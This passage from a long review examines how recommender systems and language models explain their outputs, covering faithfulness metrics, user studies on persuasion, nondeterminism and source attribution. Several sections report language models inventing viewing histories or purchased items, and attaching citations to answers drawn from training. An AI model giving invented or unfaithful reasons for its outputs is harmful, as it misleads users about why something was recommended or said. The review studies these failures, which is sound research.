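XRec's explanations matched the references better for users with fewer recorded interactions, and about as well for users missing from the training data as for users in it. Ma and colleagues count this as a strength. The result also suggests that an explanation can score well while depending little on the recommender's information about the user.

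Zhang and colleagues instead gave a second recommender the user's history and a written explanation of the next item, then measured how often it ranked that item in its top ten.

| Explanation supplied | Yelp | KuaiRec (short videos) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Random text from the training data | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| PETER | 1.4% | 18.3% |
| PEPLER | 1.7% | 19.4% |
| XRec | 1.9% | 19.7% |
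| SELLER, their own model | 2.3% | 21.3% |

On the video data, XRec's explanations helped barely more than random ones, and those from PETER and PEPLER did slightly worse than no explanation. SELLER's helped most, but this doesn't show that they contain the real reasons for the recommendations. The systems are given the item they are explaining, so a text can help just by hinting at the item's category. SELLER also learned from texts in which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described what a user might want from a category, such as a family-friendly restaurant nearby. Those texts avoid the problem with reviews, but they are only plausible guesses.

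### Similar wording, unsupported statements

Kabongo and Guigue tested six systems, including NRT, PETER, PEPLER and XRec, on five categories of Amazon products: toys, clothing, beauty, sports and mobile phones. They compared a common measure of similarity, BERTScore, with a check of individual statements. The sweater shows how the two can diverge. Its reference explanation contains three statements: the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is right. Suppose a system writes:

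"The user would appreciate this product because it has a really cute design and the material feels soft."

BERTScore represents each word by numbers that reflect its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages into an F1 score. The example would score high because almost every word in it also appears in the reference, and "soft" can pair with "cheap", which is used in the same kind of phrase.

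For the statement check, a language model splits the system's text into separate claims and classifies each one as supported or unsupported by the reference. The reference supports the claim about the cute design but not the one about the soft material, so precision is 50%. Recall, the share of the reference's statements that the system's text covers, is one in three.

Across all systems and categories, BERTScore F1 was between 0.81 and 0.90. Precision ranged from 4.38% for NRT on toys to 32.88% for XRec on sports products, so about two thirds of the statements were unsupported even in the best case. Recall ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%. Stock wording may explain part of the high BERTScore, because a fixed rule assembles the reference texts from phrases such as "The user would appreciate this product because", which a system can learn to repeat without learning anything about the product.

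An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, because the sweater might feel soft to somebody else. The system also has to predict one customer's opinions before that customer has written them down, so no system could be expected to reach 100%. Kabongo and Guigue also used a model that estimates whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. In four of the five categories, XRec's statements were on average more likely to contradict the closest statement in the reference than to follow from it.

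The best system differed between the two checks. XRec had the highest precision in four categories on the first check and the lowest in four on the second. The finding that all six systems score poorly is therefore more reliable than any ranking of them.

All six are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The newest, XRec, runs on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A current model with access to the product description would probably invent fewer qualities, but the description would not include the recommender's reason for putting the sweater first. Kabongo and Guigue's measures could not detect whether an explanation gives that reason, because they compare the text with a review, not with the recommender's calculation.

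### True statements about the wrong qualities

An explanation can be factually correct and still cite something the user doesn't care about. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who likes warm, funny films and is recommended a prison drama with themes of hope and redemption. The explanation praises the film's realistic portrayal of suffering. The film does portray suffering realistically, but that is the kind of thing she has avoided.

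Wang and Liu measure this separately from factual errors. Software extracts the qualities an explanation mentions and checks whether the user praised them in past reviews. It compares any quality the user hasn't praised with the average of those the user has, and counts it as off-taste if the similarity is too low. G-Refer, a system that retrieves facts from a graph before writing, did much better on facts than on taste. Wang and Liu's own system, PURE, narrowed the gap.

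| Data | G-Refer: wrong facts | G-Refer: off-taste | PURE: wrong facts | PURE: off-taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 11.2% | 45.5% | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| Films and TV | 9.5% | 31.5% | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Yelp | 18.6% | 55.2% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

The figures are average shares of the qualities mentioned. The measure of taste is only an estimate, and an average may poorly describe someone who loves both gentle comedies and grim war films. Still, when people compared pairs of explanations from the two systems, their choices agreed with the measure in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the data.

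PURE searches for chains of facts that link the user's past items to the recommended one, and prioritises specific chains that match her tastes. This makes the explanation more plausible but could make it less faithful. If the recommender picked the prison drama because she had once watched a crime series, an explanation about hope and friendship would match her tastes better but hide the reason for the recommendation. Hasami and Mansoury's filter carries the same risk, because it leaves films that are out of character for the user out of the explanation.

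### Rewarding the text and leaving the ranking alone

Teaching a recommender to explain itself could make its recommendations worse. *Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) avoids this by freezing the recommender and training only a separate language model, rewarding it for good explanations. In a test on fantasy and romance books, ranking quality was practically unchanged (0.231 compared with 0.230, where 1 is a perfect ranking), as expected, because the training could not alter the recommender.

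The reward has a maximum of 1. An explanation can earn up to 0.5 for length (with full marks at 40 words), up to 0.3 for relevant keywords, and 0.2 for complete sentences and proper punctuation. It earns nothing for naming the cause of the recommendation.

The paper's recommender uses matrix factorisation, so "Readers who bought *Mistborn* often bought this too" would be a fair but rough description of how it works. At eight words, that explanation would score 0.1 for length and 0.2 for grammar, plus a little for any keywords. One explanation that the paper presents as a success tells a fan of *Mistborn* about magic systems and detailed world-building in about 40 words, which would score the full 0.5 for length. But the recommender learned only from readers' interactions with books. The language model received the genres and descriptions separately.

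Tiwari and Chauhan report 22.5% more clicks with explanations than without, but they simulated the clicks. Their formula for simulating clicks adds a bonus for an appealing explanation to the recommender's score, so explanations that the formula rated appealing were bound to produce more clicks. Tiwari and Chauhan also checked some explanations by hand and found invented details about books in 8% of them.

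### Training a language model to imitate the recommender

In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) use a language model as a surrogate for a recommender. They train Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the decisions of SASRec, a recommender that processes a user's history in order. Vicuna learns to name the item SASRec would recommend, rank five items as SASRec would, and predict whether SASRec would rate an item high or low for a given user. The correct answers come from SASRec, not from what users went on to buy. After training Vicuna, the researchers ask it whether the user will like an item and why.

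They compared versions that received the titles of the user's past items, SASRec's internal numbers, or both. These are the results for video games:

| What Vicuna receives | Agreement with SASRec on high or low | GPT-4's rating of the explanations (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, without the training | 50.3% | 2.07 |
| Titles | 83.7% | 2.32 |
| SASRec's numbers | 93.9% | 1.67 |
| Titles and numbers | 91.9% | 2.52 |

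Guessing would give 50%. The test used only items from SASRec's top 20% or bottom half, so it left out many of the closest decisions.

The version that imitated SASRec best gave the worst explanations. It could recover only 12% of a user's past items from the numbers, and it made up items to fill the gaps. For a user who had bought a console, a charger and some adapters, it cited a Logitech keyboard that was not in the purchase history. A surrogate can therefore predict a recommender's decisions accurately and still give false reasons for them.

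Adding the titles largely solved that problem, but the reasons could still be odd. The version with titles and numbers correctly predicted that SASRec would not recommend *Far Cry 2* for the Xbox 360 to the same user. One of its reasons was that the user preferred Xbox and Nintendo platforms, but that preference seems more like a reason to recommend the game.

Lei and colleagues also checked whether the explanations reflected SASRec's scores. They trained another model to predict the scores from the explanations alone, and its error was 1.28 with the combined version's texts and 3.70 with those of the untrained Vicuna. This shows that the combined version's texts contain information about SASRec's scores. It is weaker evidence that they describe the reasons for those scores, because the published examples open with "Yes" or "No", and that word alone would help predict the score.

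In another demonstration, they asked for two explanations of the same recommendation, one about games consoles and one about genres, and got different reasons each time. They present this as a way to adapt explanations to what the user wants to know. But finding out whether the console or the genre mattered more requires testing SASRec itself, for example by removing the user's PlayStation games from the history and running it again. Their evaluation doesn't include such a test.

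### When the language model is the recommender

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the language model is the recommender. It receives a user's history as text and writes the recommendation. The same model can write the reason, so no second model has to infer how the recommender works. But the reason is also generated text, and the model could probably write an equally convincing one for a different recommendation. How far language models can explain their own answers is a question that isn't specific to recommendations.

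Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) list some problems with using language models to recommend items in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*. A language model may recommend a film that doesn't exist, unless the developer restricts it to a catalogue. Its explanations may be persuasive but inaccurate. If developers train it heavily on individual users' preferences, it may mention only an item's good points, which gives a biased picture even though every statement is true.

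Researchers' checks can also miss why an item was recommended. In *HELM*, Mehta (2026) tested recommenders built on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and an earlier model called P5. The automated measure of "faithfulness" is the share of an explanation's claims about an item that match the item's catalogue data. The description "a quiet, slow drama" counts as faithful if it matches the film's catalogue data, even if GPT-4 picked the film for another reason.

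Mehta also found that GPT-4 concentrated its recommendations on fewer items than conventional collaborative filtering did. On a scale where 0 means that every item appears equally often, GPT-4 scored 0.73 and collaborative filtering 0.58. If a film was recommended partly because it was famous, an explanation that mentioned only its mood would pass the check but omit part of the cause.

### Turning counterfactuals into sentences

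Explanations are tied most closely to the cause of a recommendation when the recommender runs first and the text is written afterwards. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) start by using existing methods, including ACCENT, to find a set of films from the user's history whose removal pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. These sets are often too long to show to a user, averaging 10 to 21 films depending on the method.

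A language model receives up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 others from the user's history. The input gives only their genres and release years, so the model can't use what it learned about specific titles in training. It then completes the sentence "Because you watched…" with a pattern that should fit the removed films and not the others.

Cahlik and colleagues score a sentence's correctness as the share of removed films that fit it. Its informativeness is that share minus the share of the remaining films that fit. Some of their examples, with the scores as percentages, show why both are needed:

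| "Because you watched…" | Removed films that fit | Remaining films that fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramas from the 1960s to the 1990s | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Mystery and action films from the 1970s to the 1990s | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Comedies and dramas from the 1990s | 53% | 45% | 8 points |
| Comedies from the 1980s and 1990s | 25% | 45% | −20 points |

The sentence about comedies and dramas fits more of the removed films than any other sentence does, but it describes the rest of the user's history almost as well. Most of the films that the last sentence points the user towards weren't in the set.

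Average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, and informativeness from 0.07 to 0.22, across three language models and seven ways of finding the sets. Both usually improved when the researchers trained the language models further on examples of better and worse sentences. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better, especially if they could use titles and plots. But a removal method picks films for their effect on the ranking, so some sets may have no theme for any model to find.

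The sentence can therefore fail to identify what caused the recommendation, even though the list did. Suppose a viewer has watched 110 films, and removing a particular ten would make a recommendation disappear. If she deletes every film that fits the sentence about mystery and action films, then at the rates in the table she would delete 4 of the 10 films that matter and 15 of the 100 others. The original ten were a tested explanation, but these 19 are a different set, and the recommendation might remain after she deletes them.

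Cahlik and colleagues' scores compare the sentence with the list, but they don't report what the recommender does when the films that fit the sentence are removed. This would be fairly easy to test because their recommender takes the user's history as input and needs no retraining. They could delete the 19 films from the history, run the recommender again and check whether the original recommendation is still in the top five.

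## Do explanations help people choose, or only persuade them?

Recommendations are a matter of taste, so there is no objective answer to check them against. A bank can check whether paying off a debt would have changed its decision, but nobody can check in advance whether a viewer will enjoy a film's slow-building dread. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) contrasts recommendation with image classification, where whether a picture shows a cat or a dog doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

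In Chen and colleagues' survey, effectiveness serves the user, while persuasiveness mainly serves the provider and doesn't require an honest account of how the recommender works. But they use "effectiveness" broadly enough to include satisfaction and trust, and a viewer can be satisfied with an explanation that leads her to a film she dislikes.

### Comparing expectation with experience

Researchers separate helping from persuading by measuring the gap between a person's ratings of an item before and after trying it. Bilgic and Mooney introduced this measure in 2005 for a book recommender. Tintarev and Masthoff, who adopted it, also considered asking people whether an explanation had helped, but thought the answers would partly measure satisfaction. Ratings given before trying the item may also partly measure persuasion.

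The measure needs some care. Suppose a viewer rates three films from 1 to 7, first from their explanations and then after watching them.

| Film | Expected | After watching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average difference is zero, although the explanations misled her about two of the three films. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore average the sizes of the differences, ignoring direction, which gives 2 here. They look at direction separately to see whether people expected too much or too little.

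Useless explanations can still score well. For example, if the viewer learned nothing and answered 4 every time, her average gap would be only 0.67. Tintarev and Masthoff let participants answer "no opinion" and reported how many did.

It is also hard to let people try the items. A film takes two hours and a camera costs hundreds of pounds, so many studies use a substitute. Bilgic and Mooney had people read online reviews instead of the books themselves. If those reviews are too generous, the second rating will be too high, and an accurate explanation will seem to have made people underrate the book.

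### What the early studies measured

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000) by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, one of the first experiments, compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. Simple displays, such as a histogram of other people's ratings or the system's past accuracy, persuaded people more than abstract ones did. Mentioning a favourite actor also had a strong effect, though responses varied widely. As Tintarev and Masthoff point out, the study measured persuasion and not effectiveness, so it could not show whether people would have enjoyed the films.

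Bilgic and Mooney found that a bar chart of mostly positive ratings tends to make people expect too much of an item. This is a reason to worry about the difference between persuading people and helping them choose, because a histogram of ratings had been among the most persuasive displays in the earlier experiment.

Later researchers tested more kinds of display and considered more aims. *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds* (2011) considers efficiency, effectiveness, satisfaction and trust. It suggests measuring efficiency by how long people take to decide, and effectiveness by whether they are satisfied with their decision. The same group later compared ten types of explanation and found that tag clouds, which display keywords about an item, were particularly good at satisfying users and making the system seem transparent, even though they took more effort to read.

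### Personalised explanations pleased people more

Tintarev and Masthoff expected that people would judge items better if the explanation mentioned the features they cared about. They tested this in four experiments. Participants first stated their preferences, such as favourite actors or the importance of a camera's zoom. The software then picked items at random, so the quality of a recommender could not affect the results. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews as a substitute for trying the items.

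| Experiment | Participants | Average gap, not personalised | Average gap, personalised | Rating of explanation, not personalised | Rating of explanation, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |

In all three experiments, people rated the personalised explanations higher on a scale of 1 to 7 but predicted their own later opinions less accurately with them. The difference in ratings was statistically significant for cameras and in the first film experiment. The difference in prediction accuracy was significant only for cameras.

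The camera result is less solid than it looks. Nearly 17% of the first ratings in the non-personalised group were "no opinion", compared with under 2% in the personalised group. Leaving these out probably makes the non-personalised explanations look better than they were, since people may have declined to rate the cameras they found hardest to judge. However, the personalised group gave more "no opinion" ratings in the second film experiment.

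The reviews are another weakness, because about 88% of the ratings for the cameras were good and participants' own ratings generally rose after they read the reviews. In the fourth experiment, 48 people therefore watched short films lasting 3 to 30 minutes. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from the four experiments that personalisation harmed effectiveness, though it may have improved satisfaction.

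The researchers had suspected that favourite actors are a poor guide to whether someone will like a film, because an actor's performances vary. That can't explain the camera result. Everyone in the non-personalised group saw the camera's price, brand and type, which may tell a buyer more about it than the features she considers important.

### People preferred invented reasons

Language models make personalised explanations easy to write, and they can also invent the personal details. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared explanations written with different amounts of information. Their film recommender was PGPR, the system that searches for paths through a knowledge graph. They took 989 recommendations for 100 users and had a language model, gpt-oss, explain each one using 18 versions of a prompt. The versions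 combined four kinds of information:

- whether the reader was a layperson or knew how recommenders work
- up to 20 films the user had watched
- the path PGPR had found, in most cases with a description of how PGPR works
- an instruction to make the recommender more transparent to the user

When the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, gpt-oss made up a viewing history or a favourite genre for her, as did a larger and a smaller model. When given both the real history and the path, gpt-oss used the path and ignored the rest of the history.

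Fourteen language models, including gpt-oss itself, then rated the explanations from all 18 versions, and 216 people each rated eight explanations from one of five versions. Both groups gave scores from 1 to 5 for six statements, such as whether the explanation was satisfying, made the system more transparent or convinced them to watch the film.

| What gpt-oss received, besides the film | People's average | Language models' average |
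|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency instruction | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, history, transparency instruction | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| PGPR's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Of the five versions, people gave the highest scores to one that had no facts about the user's preferences or the recommender, so it could be right about them only by luck. They gave the lowest scores to the only version that used the path behind the recommendation. The top four averages are close, so the study is better evidence that people disliked the path explanations than that they preferred invented histories to real ones.

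Averaged over all five versions, people agreed most that the explanation would help them notice when recommendations were wrong (3.78) and least that it convinced them to watch the film (3.13). Invented reasons can therefore make people confident that they could catch the system's mistakes, even though such reasons give them no way to do so.

Participants agreed very little with one another, so an average preference for one version is a poor predictor of what a particular viewer would like. Agreement within each group was between 0.04 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

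The explanations also changed how the language models rated the films. DeepSeek's average rating of the recommendations' quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across versions of the explanations, although the recommended films were the same. The models' rankings of the explanations agreed only moderately with people's. Larger models tended to agree more closely, so Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using them to narrow down a long list of explanations before testing the remaining ones on people. They also advise developers to check facts separately, because neither people nor language models reliably detected false statements.

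### Could length explain the result?

The path explanations averaged about one sentence and 28 words, the shortest of all 18 versions. Longer explanations generally got higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from language models (0.51). Both also rated harder-to-read texts higher. People may therefore have disliked the path explanations because they were short, not because they lacked personal detail.

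The correlation can't settle this, because the path explanations were both short and rated low, which would help produce the correlation whatever the reason for the low ratings. The language models also rated longer explanations that used the path, a description of PGPR and the user's history. On average, they rated these 0.25 points higher than the explanations based on the path alone. But in the table, they rated the version with nothing about the user or the recommender 0.94 points higher than the path-only version. This suggests that length is only part of the reason for the low ratings, at least for language models. People saw none of the longer path explanations.

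A fairer test would hold length constant, for example by cutting the invented explanations to one sentence or by having a writer expand the path into a paragraph without adding claims. If people still preferred the invented version, length would no longer be a good explanation for their preference.

Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used one dataset, one writing model and one kind of recommender, and participants judged recommendations made for other people. A viewer would more easily notice a false claim that she loves westerns than the same false claim about someone else, but she might still miss a false claim about how the recommender works.

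### Reasons from a readable recommender

In another study, *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), participants received explanations of their own recommendations. The study used a form of matrix factorisation with factors that are easier to interpret than usual. The model learns five imaginary types of viewer, each with a predicted rating for every film, and treats each real user as a mixture of these types. If a viewer is 60% a type that would give a film 5 stars and 40% a type that would give it 3, her predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2.

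A language model described the types in words, such as "The Thrill Seeker". It then wrote explanations for three groups, based on the types, on films the user had liked, or on both. A fourth group got no explanation. The 326 participants, who were students and staff at a French-speaking Belgian university, each evaluated three recommended films.

The explanations made no significant difference to how much people said they liked the films. Manderlier and colleagues were testing for an effect found in a 1978 psychology experiment, in which people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. Participants did tend to agree that the explanations made them more likely to watch the films. But the researchers didn't compare participants' opinions of the films before and after watching, so we can't tell whether the explanations led to better choices.

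People found the explanations based on their own past films slightly more transparent than those based on the viewer types, even though the recommender uses the types in its calculations. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that references to familiar films made the explanations easier to relate to.

The researchers' instructions to the language model may also have contributed. The model was not allowed to mention matrix factorisation or the weights of the viewer types, so even the more faithful explanations could not show how the recommender worked. One of them recommends *Jurassic Park* for its epic action and its reflections on human ambition. Several participants complained that such explanations could apply to any film or any user. The result therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clear account of the real calculation, such as "You share most of your tastes with people who like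 thrillers, and they rate this film highly".

People were less satisfied with explanations that combined both kinds of information than with those that used only one, and found them less useful for making an informed decision. Some could not see why the explanation linked particular films.

### Written reasons on YouTube Music

Experiments on a working service can show what people do as well as what they say. In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues at Google report a two-week test on the YouTube Music home page, in a row of suggestions that introduces listeners to songs they haven't played.

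The existing system gave short reasons, such as "For fans of" a familiar artist or "Sounds like" a familiar song. In the new system, the language model Gemini reads a user's listening history, divides it into groups of similar music, suggests unfamiliar artists for each group and writes a reason for each suggestion. It does this in advance so that it doesn't delay the home page. Other software removes artists the user has already played and invented artists, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben".

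Engagement with the row rose by 22.4% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 27.9%), and a measure of discovery rose by 8.1% (0.9% to 15.2%). These gains could have come from better suggestions, better reasons or both, so Liu and colleagues ran another test, switching off one part at a time.

| Part switched off | Engagement | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons only | Fell almost as much as without the whole system | Fell partly |
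| New source of suggestions only | Hardly changed | Fell partly |
| Both | Fell | Fell significantly |

This is strong evidence that the written reasons caused most of the extra engagement, because the available songs and the page design stayed the same when Google removed the reasons. Discovery seems to have depended on both parts. Liu and colleagues don't give figures for this further test, so the size of each effect is unclear. The main test also compared written reasons only with short ones, so it doesn't show how much better written reasons are than no reason at all.

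The test doesn't show that the reasons were faithful, either. The new system also attaches Gemini's reasons to songs by the same artists that the older system chose. Gemini's reasons can't be why those songs became candidates. Another model then ranks the songs by predicted engagement, which doesn't appear in the written reasons.

Liu and colleagues take the results as evidence that written reasons lower a "trust barrier" to unfamiliar music. That is plausible, but more appealing wording could produce the same increase without helping anyone judge a song. They call their discovery measure "retention" but don't define it. If it counts listeners who return to a new artist, it would be some evidence that people liked what they found. They don't report ratings after listening or compare what people expected with what they heard.

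### When is persuasion good for the user?

Persuasion can help people when habit keeps them from things they would enjoy. Liu and colleagues argue that listeners want new music but hesitate to choose an unknown artist over a favourite. If a one-sentence explanation gets a listener to try a song, she may find an artist she'll listen to for years, and she can skip the song after 20 seconds if she dislikes it.

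A service can test this argument by looking at what happens after people press play. Suppose written reasons raise the number of plays from 100 to 122, with these invented results:

| Reason shown | Plays | Songs people liked | Songs people didn't like | Share liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short template | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Written for the listener | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

The written reasons made people slightly worse at picking songs, leading to six more songs that somebody liked but 16 more that disappointed. Most listeners would probably accept that trade for songs. They would be much less likely to accept it for cameras, which cost £448 on average in Tintarev and Masthoff's experiment. In earlier work, the same researchers found that people considered explanations that oversold an item less helpful than ones that undersold it. Overselling was especially harmful when the purchase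 was expensive.

A company that wants to persuade people also has little reason to mention drawbacks. Tintarev and Masthoff warned one participant, in a personalised explanation, that a film belonged to a genre she didn't want to see. Such a warning could spare her a film she would dislike, but a service that judged its explanations by clicks would count it as a failure. To count it as a success, the service would have to measure whether people skip more of the items they would have disliked, as well as whether they try more of the ones they like.

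An explanation can persuade people without being true. If an explanation that cites an invented history attracts as many clicks as one that cites the real history, a company that measures only clicks has no commercial reason to pay for faithful explanations. A false reason may do little harm to someone who only wants a song for the next three minutes, but it could mislead a listener who is trying to correct her recommendations.

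## What makes a language system's output hard to explain?

Older language systems often produced a single label. A film site, for example, might use a text classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative. A simple classifier gives every word a weight, such as +2 for "good" and −2 for "bad", and labels the review positive if the weights add up to more than zero. The site can explain the label by listing the words and their weights. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model makes a separate choice for each one.

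### One token at a time

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace her ten-year-old washing machine. The language model behind it writes the reply in these steps:

1. It splits her message into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each, which it learned in training.
2. It passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and artificial neurons then transform the result. The list for "machine" comes to reflect that this one washes clothes and is ten years old.
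3. It turns the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z stands for the scores, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks it. With made-up scores and a vocabulary of only three tokens, the first choice might look like this:

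| First token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Repair | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| That | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, about one user in four would get a reply that starts with "Repair". The rest of the reply would probably argue for a repair, because the model continues whatever text it has begun. A full explanation of that advice would have to include the random draw that produced "Repair", but the draw would not appear in any of the reply's arguments.

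### Each token is both output and input

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that asking what caused an output can therefore mean several things. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words it has already written help explain why a word like "noir" comes next, but the English word "black" explains why it is "noir" rather than "blanc" (white).

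Nguyen had a small model answer 120 questions and measured how much each part of the preceding text contributed to its next token. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the importance, and the question received 25%. If a chatbot puts an invented fact in a summary, most of the importance may go to the words it had just written. A developer could easily conclude that the source document played little part, when a passage in it may have led the chatbot to write those words.

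A token can also affect much later text. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the first 200 tokens of reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the first token to "To", and let the model continue. On school maths problems, the smallest of the three models continued for 419 tokens on average, compared with 1,461 after the original opening. Its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

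The other 199 tokens were the same, so the first token must have influenced the later text directly. Much of that influence came through a small share of later positions. When the researchers stopped the models from attending to the first token at those positions, the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. Someone reading the reasoning would have little reason to suspect that the word "Okay" had affected its length.

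Diffusion language models start with masked or noisy text and refine it in repeated passes, rather than writing from left to right. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that explaining their output requires following all the passes, because the answer forms gradually.

### The same prompt can produce different answers

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts on two small, older models at this setting and found that about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run did.

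*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces nondeterminism in LLM output to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two tokens with similar scores the model chooses.

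The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of additions. Doing so made all 1,000 texts identical, but in a separate speed test it raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

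According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these variations between runs matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and long answers are more likely to be affected because they contain more tokens. The variations also make explanations harder to check. If a developer removes a word from the prompt and the reply changes, the developer has to run both versions several times to find out whether the word mattered or the reply might have changed anyway.

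### Words work in combination

A fixed weight for each word can't capture what "not" does. Suppose a better classifier gives these scores:

| Review | Score | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was good | +2 | |
| The film was not good | −1 | −3 |
| The film was bad | −2 | |
| The film was not bad | +1 | +3 |

The average effect of "not" is zero, although it reverses the verdict both times. The loan example had a similar problem when a missed payment and a high debt together removed extra points, but a bank can list the few combinations its formula uses. In language, almost any words can affect one another, and a 300-token message contains 44,850 pairs of tokens and nearly 4.5 million groups of three.

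The words that jointly affect a system's output may also be far apart. Sun gives the example of a system that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" appears in both, and this match supports the claim. Separate scores for the two occurrences would not show the match.

### There is no neutral sentence

The bank compared its applicant with an average applicant, but sentences such as "The film was not bad" and "Where is the station?" have no average. Deleting a word to see its effect doesn't solve the problem. Removing "not" from the review reverses its meaning, and removing "bad" leaves the fragment "The film was not". If the model's output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the unnatural text that remains. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text can even make a model refuse to answer. They also cite work in which models still predicted a review's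 sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a neutral input. Nguyen's experiments replace each token's numbers with zeros, which correspond to no word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lets any token in the vocabulary take the missing word's place. Another option is a text meant to have no content, such as "N/A". But Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes a method that gives a model "N/A" to find out which answers it favours without any content to judge. Each substitute changes the comparison and can therefore change the explanation, as the choice of baseline did for the loan applicant.

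### Prompt, documents or training

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the chatbot replies "1932" with a link. The date may come from the user's message, the linked page or what the model learned in training. The text looks the same in all three cases, so the user can't tell from it whether to check her own assumption, the page, or the model's knowledge, which may be wrong or out of date.

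In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested whether language models follow the prompt or what they learned in training when the two disagree. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, followed by a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer before seeing the false statement, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the five models tested still followed the false statement in 6% to 71% of cases. Whether an answer comes from the prompt or from training therefore depends on the order of the conversation and the wording of the request, as well as on the facts in dispute.

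A citation doesn't prove that an answer came from the cited passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. In the bridge example, they would change 1932 to 1957 throughout the passages. If the model then answers 1957, it used the passages, and if it still answers 1932, it relied on its training. Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from training. In the four models that cited consistently, 89% to 100% of the answers that came from training still carried a citation.

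The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, 4.6% of answers came from training when the gap was two to five years, and 16.3% when it was more than a century. The test also creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory that is usually absent. If both give 1932, even a correct citation doesn't show which one produced the answer. Larger models may make some conflicts visible. In about a quarter of all cases, the answers of the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, included both dates and an objection to the source.

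### Small changes in wording

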